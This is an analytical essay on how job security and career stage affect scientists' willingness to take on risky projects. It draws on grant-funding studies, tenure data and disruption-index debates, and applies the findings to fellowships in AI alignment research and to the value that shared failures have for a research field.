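If a failed project ends a research career with probability 0.3, someone with 35 years left loses 10.5 expected years of research, while someone with 10 years left loses 3. Having more years left makes learning more valuable, but it also means losing more if forced out.

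Both researchers lose 30 percent of their remaining time, and a success would be worth more to the newcomer, who has 35 years left, so the absolute figures make her position look worse than it is. The table gives the break-even beliefs for these two career lengths from the simple bandit example, which takes both effects into account.

| Chance that a failure ends her career | 35 years left | 10 years left |
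|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 12.6% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 7.4% | 8.5% |

If both researchers face a 30 percent chance of exit, the newcomer's threshold is only slightly lower than the senior researcher's. If only the senior researcher is secure, the senior researcher's threshold is 2.4 percent and the newcomer's is 7.4 percent, so the newcomer should be about three times as demanding.

Many newcomers would also leave research before 35 years anyway. If a newcomer has a 5 percent chance each year of leaving for unrelated reasons, such as family or a better offer, she can expect about 16.5 more years in research. A 30 percent chance of exit reduces that by about 5 years. She therefore loses less from a failure than if she would otherwise stay for 35 years, but she also has less time to use a success.

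### What happens after an early setback

The best evidence on recovery comes from scientists who narrowly missed a grant. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used applications made between 1990 and 2005 for the R01, the main NIH research grant. Among scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, it compared those who scored just below the funding line with those who scored just above it. The two groups were similar beforehand on every measured characteristic. The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

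Wang and colleagues estimate that a narrow miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. There was already a gap in the year after the miss, when 11.2 percent fewer of the near-miss group were active. Some of the scientists who stopped applying for or receiving NIH grants probably continued in research with other funding, so the estimate likely overstates exit from science as a whole.

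Those who remained published about as many papers as the narrow winners, and in the first five years 16.1 percent of their papers were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the winners. They had $270,000 less NIH money per person during those years, though the difference disappeared afterwards. Wang and colleagues also estimated a 34 percent increase in citations per paper using a statistical method that allows for smooth differences between applicants with different scores, but this result is only just statistically significant.

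One possible explanation is that the less able or less determined near-miss applicants left, so those who remained were a more select group. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those whose removal most raised the hit rate of the remaining winners. The near-miss group still did better, so selection doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Changes of topic, institution and collaborators don't explain it either, nor do attempts at more novel research. Wang and colleagues suggest that greater effort or persistence might explain it, but they couldn't observe either.

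Averaged over everyone who applied, the near-miss group's higher dropout rate and its survivors' greater later success roughly cancel. If all the narrow winners had stayed active and 12.6 percent of the near-miss group had left, the near-miss group would have produced about 6 percent more highly cited papers per original applicant. If only 70 percent of the winners had stayed, and the near-miss group's retention had again been 12.6 percentage points lower, it would have produced about 1 percent fewer. This rough calculation counts people who left as producing nothing. The average also hides the fact that the survivors' later success did not help the people who left.

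*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), a study from the Netherlands, is less encouraging. It tested for the Matthew effect, the tendency of early success to bring more success, among early-career applicants to a large funding program. Applicants who scored just below the funding cutoff won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. Part of the gap arose because people who missed the first grant were less likely to apply for others. Bol's *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports that narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds had a 50 percent greater chance of being a professor by early 2018 than those who narrowly missed.

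The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues' figures on citations and funding cover people who stayed in the NIH system. Bol and colleagues' figures on funding and rank also include scientists who gave up applying after one rejection, which lowers the average for their group. Recovery seems to be common among people who continue, but a setback makes continuing less likely.

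Neither study directly tests whether scientists recover from a failed high-risk project. A scientist who narrowly misses a grant doesn't get the money, but she still has a proposal that reviewers rated almost good enough to fund. If she had instead spent three years on a project that produced nothing, she would have lost that time and have a gap in her publication record. Both studies also compare people close to the funding line, so they provide little evidence about recovery from a worse result.

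### What risk costs at renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt come closer to risk-taking itself. They studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, counting a grant with several lead investigators once for each. About 45 percent of the cycles ended in renewal. For each cycle, they measured risk in four ways from the papers the grant had produced:

- Extreme outcomes: the gap in citations between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers.
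- Disruption: how often later work cited the grant's most disruptive paper without citing that paper's own sources.
- Pivoting: how many combinations of subject terms were new to the investigator.
- Standing out: how many combinations didn't appear in other funded proposals reviewed by the same panel.

On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed less often. The table compares the safest and riskiest tenths of grants, after adjusting for the investigator's background, past citations and past funding. The third column also adjusts for the number and quality of papers from the cycle. The last column shows how much larger the penalty was for investigators on their first major NIH grant, as a percentage of the penalty for others, with a 95 percent range calculated from the standard errors.

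| Measure of risk | Lower renewal rate for riskiest grants | After adjusting for papers | Additional penalty for new investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 points | 4.3 points | 32% (12% to 52%) |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points | 15% (−2% to 33%) |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 25% (0% to 50%) |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 80% (35% to 124%) |

New investigators seem to be penalized more for risk, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and for disruption the data are compatible with no difference. The absolute effect is small. If the gap between a grant's best and worst papers is 50 percentile points wider, an experienced investigator's chance of renewal is about 6 percentage points lower and a new investigator's about 8 percentage points lower. When Azoulay and Greenblatt look instead at investigators within ten years of their training,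 the additional penalty is larger for extreme outcomes and disruption, but the estimate for pivoting is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Members of the US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine appear to face a smaller penalty on most measures, though the margins of error are again wide. This fits the view that an established reputation protects scientists after a disappointing result. But the penalty doesn't shrink at the second or third renewal of the same grant, so experience with one line of work doesn't seem to protect them in the same way.

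Azoulay and Greenblatt make no causal claim, because weaker projects may look risky on these measures and also deserve to lose their funding. Two other findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally received more citations in patents later, as one would expect if panels had held them to a higher standard. Grants with more novel combinations of subject terms were renewed more often, so panels don't simply dislike new ideas.

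These figures allow a rough estimate of how often risk ends a career. If losing a renewal drives people out as often as a narrow miss did in Wang and colleagues' study, a drop of 10 percentage points in the chance of renewal would add only about 1.3 points to the chance of leaving. That is well below the 7 percent or so at which a newcomer loses the advantage of her longer horizon over a secure senior researcher. On this evidence, a scientist who already has her own laboratory and grant can usually take risks without much danger to her career, even if she is fairly new.

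The estimate is probably too low for everyone else. Azoulay and Greenblatt leave out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. The investigators they studied were also already successful, and on average had started their grants 18.7 years after their final degree. A postdoc whose only project fails has no other grants and no laboratory, and may not get a second chance to apply.

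### Job security in alignment

Many alignment researchers work on fellowships or short grants, so they are closer to the postdoc than to the scientist with her own laboratory. A short position is a problem even for someone who has chosen a good direction. Suppose a good direction produces a success every five years on average, as in the earlier examples. A researcher working on one has an 82 percent chance of no success after one year, 67 percent after two years, and 37 percent after five.

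Frequent reviews therefore remove people whose long shots would have worked. Suppose a researcher stays with one good direction, and each review without a success has a 30 percent chance of ending her career in the field. She has an 85 percent chance of reaching her first success if reviews come every five years, but a 42 percent chance if they come every year. The earlier exit calculation assumed that one year was enough to tell a good direction from a bad one, so it understates the danger for a researcher on a one-year fellowship.

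However, losing a post does not have to end a career. An alignment researcher with strong machine learning skills could probably find well-paid work elsewhere and might return later. If everyone who left came back after three years, a 30 percent chance of having to leave would mean an expected loss of 0.9 years instead of 10.5. The loss would be the same for a researcher with ten years left, so having a longer career ahead would no longer make failure worse. The chance of returning may therefore matter as much as the chance of having to leave.

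Whether later work can make up for a failure also depends on the choice of project. Suppose a newcomer spends her fellowship on an unusual approach that only two teams pursue, and hopes that one of them will hire her. If the approach fails, those jobs may disappear too. But if the project also teaches her to run large experiments, she can use that skill on other teams. Failure is then much easier to recover from, even if the project is no more likely to succeed.

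Funders can make failure easier to recover from by guaranteeing fellows a further year of pay if an ambitious project fails. This gives a fellow time to produce something safer before she applies elsewhere.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the chance that a failed long shot ends an alignment researcher's career, compared with the chance that a disappointing safe project does. To measure this, funders would have to record each project's estimated chance of success before it began, because people tend to see a project as a bad idea once they know it failed. They would then need to follow early-career and senior researchers for several years, including those who left the field, to see who returned.

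Researchers whose projects fail may differ in ability from those whose projects succeed. Studying failures with outside causes, such as a competing team publishing first or a company withdrawing access to the AI system under study, would help separate the effect of failure from that of ability. A stronger test would be to offer an extra year of funding to a random selection of fellows whose risky projects had failed. If far more of them than of the other fellows with failed projects were still doing alignment research five years later, short posts would be a major reason failure is hard to recover from.

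A small field may have too few researchers for such a study. It would need about 390 in each group to distinguish a 7 percent chance of exit from a 13 percent chance with reasonable confidence. A single alignment funder is unlikely to have records of that many failed long shots, so several would have to pool their data.

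## What careers show about risk and career stage

Databases of scientific papers cover millions of careers, whereas a study of alignment researchers would have a small sample. The evidence from these databases is mixed on whether scientists take more risks early or late in their careers. Early-career scientists use newer ideas and more often write papers that later papers cite without citing the older work behind them. Later, scientists combine existing work in more unusual ways, and after tenure most of them add new topics. None of this measures risk directly, because the databases omit projects that never led to a paper.

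### What the measures count

Studies of careers rely on four main measures, and each can rise for reasons other than risk.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Unusual combinations of earlier work among a paper's references | The author knows several fields well, so the combination is easy for her |
| Disruption | Later papers that cite a paper without citing its references | Later authors change how they cite |
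| Topic change | Papers on subjects new to the author | Her old topic has stopped producing results |
| Spread of outcomes | The gap between an author's most-cited and least-cited papers | She publishes more, so her best and worst papers are further apart |

Unpublished failures can even reverse a comparison between career stages. Suppose newcomers and senior researchers each start 100 projects, and long shots succeed 10 percent of the time. Newcomers start 40 long shots and publish only the 4 that succeed, along with 60 safe papers. Senior researchers start 20 long shots and publish the 2 that succeed, along with 80 safe papers. They also have the time and staff to salvage papers from 9 of the 18 long shots that fail. Long shots then make up 6 percent of the newcomers' papers and 12 percent of the senior researchers', although the newcomers started twice as many.

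### Before and after tenure

If job security encourages risk, the effect should appear around tenure. Tripodi and colleagues followed 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. They count a paper as novel if at least a tenth of the pairs of journals it cites appear together less often than chance would predict. Over the period, the share of novel papers rose, while the share of papers among the most-cited 5 percent in their subfield and year fell. About two-thirds of the faculty took up a new topic after tenure and about a third dropped an old one, but nearly everyone kept at least one earlier topic. The faculty seem to have added exploratory work to their familiar work, which limits how much any one failure can harm them.

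The direction of these changes fits the view that people take more risks when failure is less of a threat to their careers. The timing fits less well, because novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break at tenure. Growing experience could produce the same gradual rise. But projects take years to reach publication, which would blur any sudden change, so the lack of a break is only weak evidence against an effect of job security.

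Publication rates climbed steeply until about the year before tenure and then leveled off, or declined in fields such as mathematics and economics that don't rely on laboratories. This sharp change happened around tenure whether tenure came 6 or 14 years after the PhD, and comparison groups outside the tenure system didn't show it. That fits the career-concerns model, in which people work hardest while evaluators are still forming an opinion of them. The number of years left in a career falls smoothly, so it can't easily explain a sharp change.

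The lower share of highly cited papers after tenure could result from taking more risks. Risky new topics don't seem to be the main cause, because among the roughly 5,000 people who started a new topic after tenure, papers on new topics did better than papers that continued old ones. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the old topics were yielding diminishing returns. This comparison leaves out new topics that never led to a paper, so it makes starting one look more rewarding than it was. Novelty also rose within the old topics, so riskier work there could still explain part of the decline.

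Some of the decline may come from how universities choose whom to tenure. Suppose every paper has a 5 percent chance of being highly cited throughout a career, each candidate writes 20 papers before the decision, and those with at least one highly cited paper get tenure. About 64 percent succeed. On average, 7.8 percent of their papers are highly cited before tenure and 5 percent afterwards, even though each paper's chance was always the same. Real committees consider much more than one paper, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Tripodi and colleagues don't include people who were denied tenure, and they don't claim that tenure caused the changes they describe.

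### Novelty and disruption over a whole career

A much larger study appeared in *Science* in May 2026. According to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans examined 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications each. Novelty rose and disruption fell with career age, which they measured from a scientist's first publication. The average age of the papers that scientists cited also grew by about a month for every year of their careers.

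The rise in novelty agrees with the results around tenure, and one would expect it if experience teaches scientists about more areas they can combine. The fall in disruption fits the opportunity-cost argument, because a scientist whose skills and reputation depend on existing ideas has more to lose by replacing them than a newcomer does.

Scientists cite steadily older work as their careers progress, which is harder to explain by the career horizon alone. If knowledge loses a fifth of its value each year, as in the earlier investment example, a scientist should keep her reading current until late in her career. The horizon argument can explain a steady change from the start only if knowledge keeps its value for a long time. Habit and growing administrative work are at least as plausible explanations.

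An earlier version of the research, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), also suggests that the number of years left isn't the whole explanation. References aged faster for scientists whose most-cited paper came in their first five years than for those whose came after twenty years. Scientists who moved to another institution, changed topics or worked with younger coauthors cited newer work than those who didn't. Cui and colleagues write that they cannot identify causal mechanisms. For example, scientists who already read widely may be more likely to move.

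### The dispute over disruption

The findings about disruption depend on an index calculated from three groups of later papers. If A papers cite a given paper but none of its references, B papers cite both, and C papers cite only the references, its disruption score is

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is based on the idea that a paper has replaced its predecessors if later authors no longer feel a need to cite them.

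Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that the index measures citing habits. They point out that a paper with three later citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites at least one. That is too little evidence to call the paper a breakthrough. They also cite research in which disruption scores did not correlate with scientists' own assessments of their work.

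Larrègue and Gingras draw their most striking evidence from the *Science* paper's data. The share of papers with a positive score was 57.5 percent in Iraq and 56 percent in Nigeria, compared with 34.3 percent in India and 26.9 percent in China. Scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China had almost the same average career age, between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so career age can't explain the gap between China and the other two. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect features of small or poorly funded research systems, or the use of local references in place of internationally known ones.

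This is a serious problem for comparisons between countries, but less so for comparisons that follow the same scientists as they get older. The *Science* paper also reports that among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell with career age in every field. Differences between countries can't easily explain that pattern, though changes in how the same scientists write and cite over their careers could.

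The length of the reference list is one such habit. Suppose 12 later papers cite a given paper but none of its references, 8 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. Its score is 4/40, or 0.10. If the author had added more references, and 80 papers instead of 20 cited only the references, the score would be 4/100, or 0.04, even though the research was the same. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) introduces a measure that removes this bias. With the new measure, disruption increases with team size, whereas the standard index makes large teams look less disruptive. This result is about teams, but if senior scientists write papers with longer reference lists, the same bias would exaggerate the decline in disruption with career age.

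Evans and his coauthors on the *Science* paper do not appear to have published a direct reply to Larrègue and Gingras, but Evans had already raised a related problem in other work. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) examines citations that count as disruptive because the citing paper cites none of the cited paper's references. In about 74 percent of these cases, the citing paper also cites none of the later work that built on the cited paper. Fang and Evans interpret this as a sign that researchers are using the cited paper as a self-contained component, such as a piece of software or a standard method, without displacing anything. They propose a separate index for papers that other researchers build on, and find that it identifies Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index does.

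A lower disruption score late in a career is therefore poor evidence that a scientist has stopped attempting long shots. Larrègue and Gingras go further and argue that researchers need a clear concept of innovation before they devise another citation index. But an index corrected to rank recognized advances more accurately would be useful even if people still disagreed about the concept.

The *Science* paper's evidence on retirement is weaker than its evidence on careers. The paper argues that American scientists came to rely on older literature because US universities had to end mandatory retirement in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference from Britain is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. In another database, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in the United Kingdom. References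 were also getting older in both countries well before 1994.

The finding that newcomers use newer ideas doesn't depend on the disruption index. Yu and colleagues compared the same biomedical scientists at different points in their careers. As first authors, the scientists cited work that was 1.15 years newer at the start of their careers than after more than thirty years. They also used 0.18 more new and important concepts per article, a large difference when the average article used 0.33. Using newer ideas could help newcomers find promising long shots, but it isn't necessarily risky, because in a fashionable area, working on the newest technique may be the easiest way to publish.

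### Who leaves, and when the best work comes

Comparing young scientists with old ones gives a misleading picture of how individuals change, because weaker researchers tend to leave. Suppose half of newcomers write papers that average 40 citations and the other half write papers that average 20, so the group averages 30. Ten years later, the weaker half has left, and everyone who stayed averages 5 fewer citations per paper than before. The group's average has still risen, from 30 to 35.

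Yu and colleagues find this pattern in biomedicine. Citations per article rise slightly and then fall with experience when they compare different scientists, but fall throughout when they follow the same scientists. A scientist's first-author articles receive 19 more citations at the start of their career than after more than thirty years. For last authors, who usually lead the laboratory, the difference is 14. The average article receives 29.5 citations. They find a similar decline when they include only last authors with careers of at least 20 years, which supports their explanation.

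Citations would fall if older scientists took more long shots that disappointed, so the decline doesn't show that they take less risk. But if they were taking more long shots, their best papers should improve, since a long shot is worth trying only for the chance of a large success. Yu and colleagues find that citations to a scientist's most-cited paper from each five-year period stay roughly level for much of the career and then decline. Scientists also publish more papers as they approach mid-career, which gives them more chances of a major success. Yu and colleagues conclude that tenure doesn't lead scientists to gamble on major breakthroughs, or at least not successfully. But their data are poorly suited to measuring tenure's effect, because biomedical scientists come up for tenure at very different times.

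Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found that among physicists who had published for at least 20 years, the most-cited paper was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of their publications. The same was true in several other fields. Scientists are therefore more likely to write their most-cited paper in the years when they publish more. If a scientist writes 60 papers in her first 20 years and 20 in the next 20, her most-cited paper has a 75 percent chance of falling in the first half of her career.

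The sample includes only people who kept publishing, so it can't show how newcomers in general perform. Among those who continued, the random timing of their best papers fits the bandit model reasonably well, since the model doesn't require young people to be better at long shots. It fits less well with the view that experience greatly improves judgment. If it did, the best papers should come disproportionately late, unless some other ability declined enough to offset the improvement.

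Tripodi and colleagues find an exception to random timing. Among tenure-line faculty, the most-cited paper in the eleven-year period tended to come before tenure, while the most novel one tended to come after. In their comparison groups outside the tenure track, the most-cited paper came at random times. The early peak could reflect extra effort before an evaluation, as the career-concerns model predicts. It could also reflect the selection described above, because people whose most-cited paper came before the tenure decision were more likely to get tenure.

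### Exploring, focusing and moving between fields

Highly cited papers often come in bursts, known as hot streaks. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied what scientists, artists and film directors did before and during these periods. For each of 20,040 scientists, they measured how widely the scientist's papers were spread across topics, on a scale from 0 (all on one topic) to 1 (each on a different topic). Four papers split evenly between two topics score 0.5.

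Scientists tended to work on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak and an unusually narrow range during it. Exploring and then focusing raised the probability of a hot streak beginning by 19.2 percent in relative terms, so a usual probability of 10 percent would become about 12 percent. Exploring without focusing afterwards, or focusing without having explored, made a hot streak less likely than usual.

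The bandit model also predicts exploration followed by focus, which makes the results difficult to use as advice. Suppose ten researchers follow the same plan and three find a good direction. Those three will appear to have explored and then focused, while the other seven will appear only to have explored. The difference between them is luck, so the poor results of exploration alone are no reason to avoid exploring.

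The results also provide little evidence about career stage. Liu and colleagues find the same pattern whether a hot streak came early or late, and in the second streak of scientists who had two. Exploring before committing may therefore be useful at any stage. These data don't test the bandit model's reason for exploring early.

Some scientists keep exploring throughout their careers. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million scientists and measured how quickly each entered new fields as they published more. The number of fields grows roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is the number of papers. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72. At that rate, someone who publishes 100 times as many papers works in about 28 times as many fields. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, the number of fields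 only triples.

Lin and colleagues studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and compared the quarter with the highest β (generalists) to the quarter with the lowest (specialists). The chance that a paper was among the most disruptive 5 percent fell with career age in every group. But generalists remained ahead throughout, and their late-career papers were about as likely to be that disruptive as the papers specialists wrote at the start of their careers. Generalists also published substantially fewer papers each year.

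One explanation is that generalists repeatedly become newcomers and are less attached to old ideas. In support of this, Lin and colleagues find that the references generalists cite most often come from later in their careers than specialists' do. If the explanation is right, the number of years left in a career matters less than whether the researcher has recently entered a field. Generalists' lower publication rate would also explain why cautious newcomers specialize, since evaluators may see fewer papers as a sign of lower ability.

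But generalists could also score higher on the disruption index because their papers attract readers from distant fields, who cite a result without citing the work behind it. Fang and Evans interpret this same pattern as the use of a self-contained component. The sample also includes only people who published for 40 years, so it leaves out anyone who had to leave science because they moved between fields. The study therefore can't show that moving between fields is safe for a newcomer.

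### Learning risk from a supervisor

The life-cycle models mostly treat researchers as alike except for their horizon, skills and security. In practice, people at the same career stage differ widely in how much risk they take, and part of the difference may come from their training. Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2026), in *Risk in science*, combined surveys with publication data on PhD students and their supervisors in the Swedish life sciences. Students whose supervisors took more risks also took more themselves. Differences between supervisors accounted for about 25 percent of the variation between students, and the association lasted for ten years, even after students had left the university and changed topics.

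Students choose their supervisors, so an adventurous student might choose an adventurous supervisor. Shibayama and colleagues therefore looked at students whose supervisor was replaced during the PhD. The longer the original supervisor had stayed, the more the student's risk-taking resembled that supervisor's and the less it resembled the replacement's. This suggests that students learn their approach to risk from their supervisors, although supervisors don't leave at random times. The association was also stronger when mentoring was more frequent, as one would expect if students were learning.

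If supervisors do pass on their attitude to risk, a senior researcher who takes on a risky project may also encourage her students to pursue such projects for another decade. That benefit would count against the opportunity-cost argument for keeping her on safe work, provided that her students can recover from a failed project. The finding also complicates comparisons between generations, because young and old scientists may differ in what their supervisors taught them as well as in career stage.

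### Why present behavior doesn't show what would be best

Scientists choose projects under the incentives they face now, so their records don't show who would gain most from long shots if jobs were secure. In the earlier example, an insecure newcomer with 35 years left had a break-even belief of 7.4 percent, and a secure senior researcher with ten years left had one of 2.4 percent. If a direction has a 5 percent chance, the senior researcher will try it and the newcomer won't, which makes long shots look better suited to senior researchers. If the newcomer's job were also secure, though, the newcomer would gain the equivalent of about 6 years of safe work by trying it, compared with about 1 for the senior researcher.

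Comparing their success rates would be misleading too. Suppose the available directions have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. The insecure newcomer tries only those above 7.4 percent, which have an average chance of 13.7 percent. The secure senior researcher tries everything above 2.4 percent, for an average of 11.2 percent. The newcomer's long shots succeed more often because she turns down more of them, so her higher success rate isn't evidence about her judgment or about whether she should take more risks.

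Novelty may also rise because evaluators, like the NIH panels described earlier, reward it while penalizing other signs of risk. A scientist who responds to those incentives could produce more novel work without becoming more willing to take risks. The incentives could even explain the whole difference between career stages, if older scientists have learned better than newcomers what panels like.

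A better study would change the incentives and record every project from the start. As Tripodi and colleagues observe, researchers can rarely run experiments on tenure, but a funder can vary the length of its fellowships. It could ask early-career and senior researchers each to propose a safe project and a long shot. Reviewers who didn't know the applicants would estimate each project's chance of success and its value. The funder would choose half of each group at random and guarantee their salaries for six years, whatever the results. The rest would receive the usual shorter support. Every researcher would then choose which of their two projects to pursue.

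If the guarantee led many more newcomers to choose the long shot, insecurity would explain much of their caution. If secure newcomers still chose differently from secure senior researchers, career stage or something associated with it would matter apart from insecurity. To find out whose long shots succeed, the funder would have to assign projects at random among people willing to do either, because otherwise each group would select which long shots it attempted. It would also record abandoned projects, follow people who left research, and ask experts to judge the results rather than rely on citations.

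The study of choices would need about 160 people in each group to distinguish a 30 percent rate of choosing the long shot from a 45 percent rate with reasonable confidence. Distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from a 15 percent one would require about 680 long shots in each group, many of which would take years to produce a result.

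## Whether the researcher's career or the field's progress is being counted

The calculations so far have mostly counted what a researcher gains from her own projects, which is why the years she has left matter so much. But other people can also use her findings, even after she retires. A project that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be a good choice for her field even if it is a bad one for her career.

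### What a risky project teaches

A risky project teaches a researcher whether she is suited to that kind of work and how to do it better, which is useful only until she retires. The project also shows whether the direction is promising. Once she publishes that result, anyone can use it, so its value depends on how long the field needs it rather than on when she retires.

Suppose a researcher spends two years on a direction that turns out to be a dead end, and that ten other people would otherwise each have spent two years on it. Safe work produces 1 unit of value a year, so she gives up 2 units. The project also teaches her skills that add 0.1 units a year to her later work. If she had 35 years left when she started, the skills are worth 3.3 units and she gains 1.3. If she had 10 years left, they are worth 0.8 units and she loses 1.2.

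If she publishes the failure before the other ten start, she also saves them 20 years of work. The project is then worth 21.3 to the field if she had 35 years left and 18.8 if she had 10. Her career stage changes the project's value to the field by only about 12 percent, although it determines whether the project is worthwhile for her.

The saving of 20 years depends on what the others would have done without her. If they would have tried the direction one at a time, and the first would have published the failure, she saves the field only two years. Two years without a success may also be too little to rule a direction out. If a good direction produces a success every five years on average, two years without one lower the chance that the direction is good from 10 percent to 6.9 percent. That is below the 9.7 percent at which the senior researcher breaks even but above the early-career researcher's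 4.8 percent, so her report of the failure should deter only the senior researcher.

Successes spread in the same way. In the simple bandit example, the break-even belief was 0.7 percent with 35 years left and 2.4 percent with 10. Now suppose that ten colleagues will switch to the direction after a year if it proves good, that the field's horizon is 20 years, and that someone takes over the explorer's post when she retires. A good direction then adds 4 a year for 20 years in the explorer's post and 4 a year for 19 years for each colleague, or 840 in total. A bad one loses one year of safe work. The break-even belief is therefore 1/841, or about 0.12 percent, whoever explores it. This estimate is too optimistic, because the tenth person to join a direction usually adds less than the first, but the explorer's retirement date still has no effect on the result.

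The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses the same reasoning in *Doing good together*. It argues that information is worth more to a member of a community than to someone acting alone, because others can act on it too. As a very rough rule, it suggests that a community should spend 5 to 30 percent of its resources on gaining information, which would mean 150 to 900 people in a community of 3,000. It adds that information is worth less if the community is slow to respond to it.

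### When others don't learn from a failure

If the explorer's findings don't reach other people, a long career is an advantage again. The table shows how the total value of the failed two-year project depends on how many of the ten others avoid the dead end because of it.

| Others who avoid the dead end | Explorer with 35 years left | Explorer with 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.3 | 18.8 |
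| 5 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| None | 1.3 | −1.2 |

Researchers often have reasons to keep failures to themselves. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that choose between a risky line of research and a safer one. A firm benefits when its competitor works in the wrong direction, so it keeps its dead ends secret, and the competitor wastes time repeating them. In the model, firms also abandon the risky line too early. Akcigit and Liu describe a central scheme that would pay firms to promptly share what they know.

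*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about incomplete work on a problem. A researcher who shares partial progress gives up an advantage over her rivals, so the reward for sharing has to make up for that loss. In the paper's simplified model, rewarding people in proportion to their contributions helps do this.

Even without rivals, a researcher may not bother to report a failure, because she does all the work of writing it up and may get almost no credit. If the write-up takes a month, she loses about 0.08 years of safe work, while a report that stops one other person from trying the same direction saves 2 years. The report is therefore worth writing for the field if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of stopping someone.

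Evidence from patents suggests that disclosure reduces duplication. The American Inventors Protection Act made US patent applications public by default 18 months after filing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* finds that the law reduced duplicated research in both the US and European patent systems. Patent applications describe inventions, though, so this is better evidence about sharing successes than about sharing failures.

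Some knowledge is also hard to write down. A researcher may learn to recognize early signs that an experiment is going wrong without being able to explain them in a paper. If she can't pass on this knowledge, it is worth more the longer she stays in research. But a senior researcher can teach it to students. If two students each learn half of the skills in the example and have 33 years left to use them, together they gain 3.3, as much as the explorer with 35 years left gained.

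Readers also have to believe that the direction failed and not just the researcher. Suppose eight of the ten others would drop a direction after a respected senior researcher failed at it, but only four would after a newcomer did, because the rest would blame the newcomer's inexperience. The senior researcher's failure is then worth 14.8 to the field and the newcomer's 9.3. The senior researcher's failure is still worth more even if the two years of safe work the senior researcher gave up would have been worth 6 instead of 2. The effect of reputation could easily outweigh the newcomer's extra years of using what she learned.

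### Many projects at once

A field can also accept more risk than a person can, because it has many projects under way. With four years left, a researcher who valued the logarithm of her output needed a 32 percent chance of success to try the long shot worth 8, compared with 12.5 percent for someone who cared only about the average. Now suppose fifty researchers, each with four years left, are considering one such long shot between them, and their funder values the logarithm of their combined output. They could complete 100 safe projects, so a failed long shot would lower the total only to 99. The long shot then needs a 12.9 percent chance of success. Pooling output across people lowers the required chance much as a longer career does.

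The field can also run many risky projects at once. If each of the fifty researchers tries one with a 20 percent chance of success, each has an 80 percent chance of producing nothing. Together they produce 80 on average, compared with 50 from safe projects. If the projects are independent, the total has only about a 10 percent chance of falling below 50.

But projects in the same field often share assumptions. Suppose all fifty long shots depend on the same theory of how future AI systems will work, which has a 50 percent chance of being right. Each long shot has a 40 percent chance of success if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each still has a 20 percent chance overall and the average total is still 80, but the field now has at least a 50 percent chance of producing nothing. The fifty projects spread risk only about as well as four independent ones, judged by the variance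 of the total.

Shared assumptions matter most when the field needs at least one success and gains little from more. Five long shots based on the same theory have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one success. A sixth based on that theory raises the chance by only 1.6 percentage points. An unrelated project with a 10 percent chance of success raises it by 5.4 points, even though it is half as likely to succeed as the sixth long shot. If many newcomers train with the same few mentors, they may adopt the same assumptions. Giving all the long shots to newcomers could then leave the field's research less varied than one would expect from the number of projects.

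### How competition for credit spreads scientists out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows that competition for credit can lead researchers to choose a less promising project, which few would do just to add variety. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models, which everyone agrees is less likely to work. If each chemist picks the better method, nobody tries the other one.

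Let N be the number of chemists and n the number who use the better method. In one version of the model, a method with m people working on it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−km)),

where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. If p₁ is the value of p for the better method and p₂ its value for the other, the community does best when

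n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With 30 chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the best split is 16 on the better method and 14 on the other. This gives the community a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone uses the better method.

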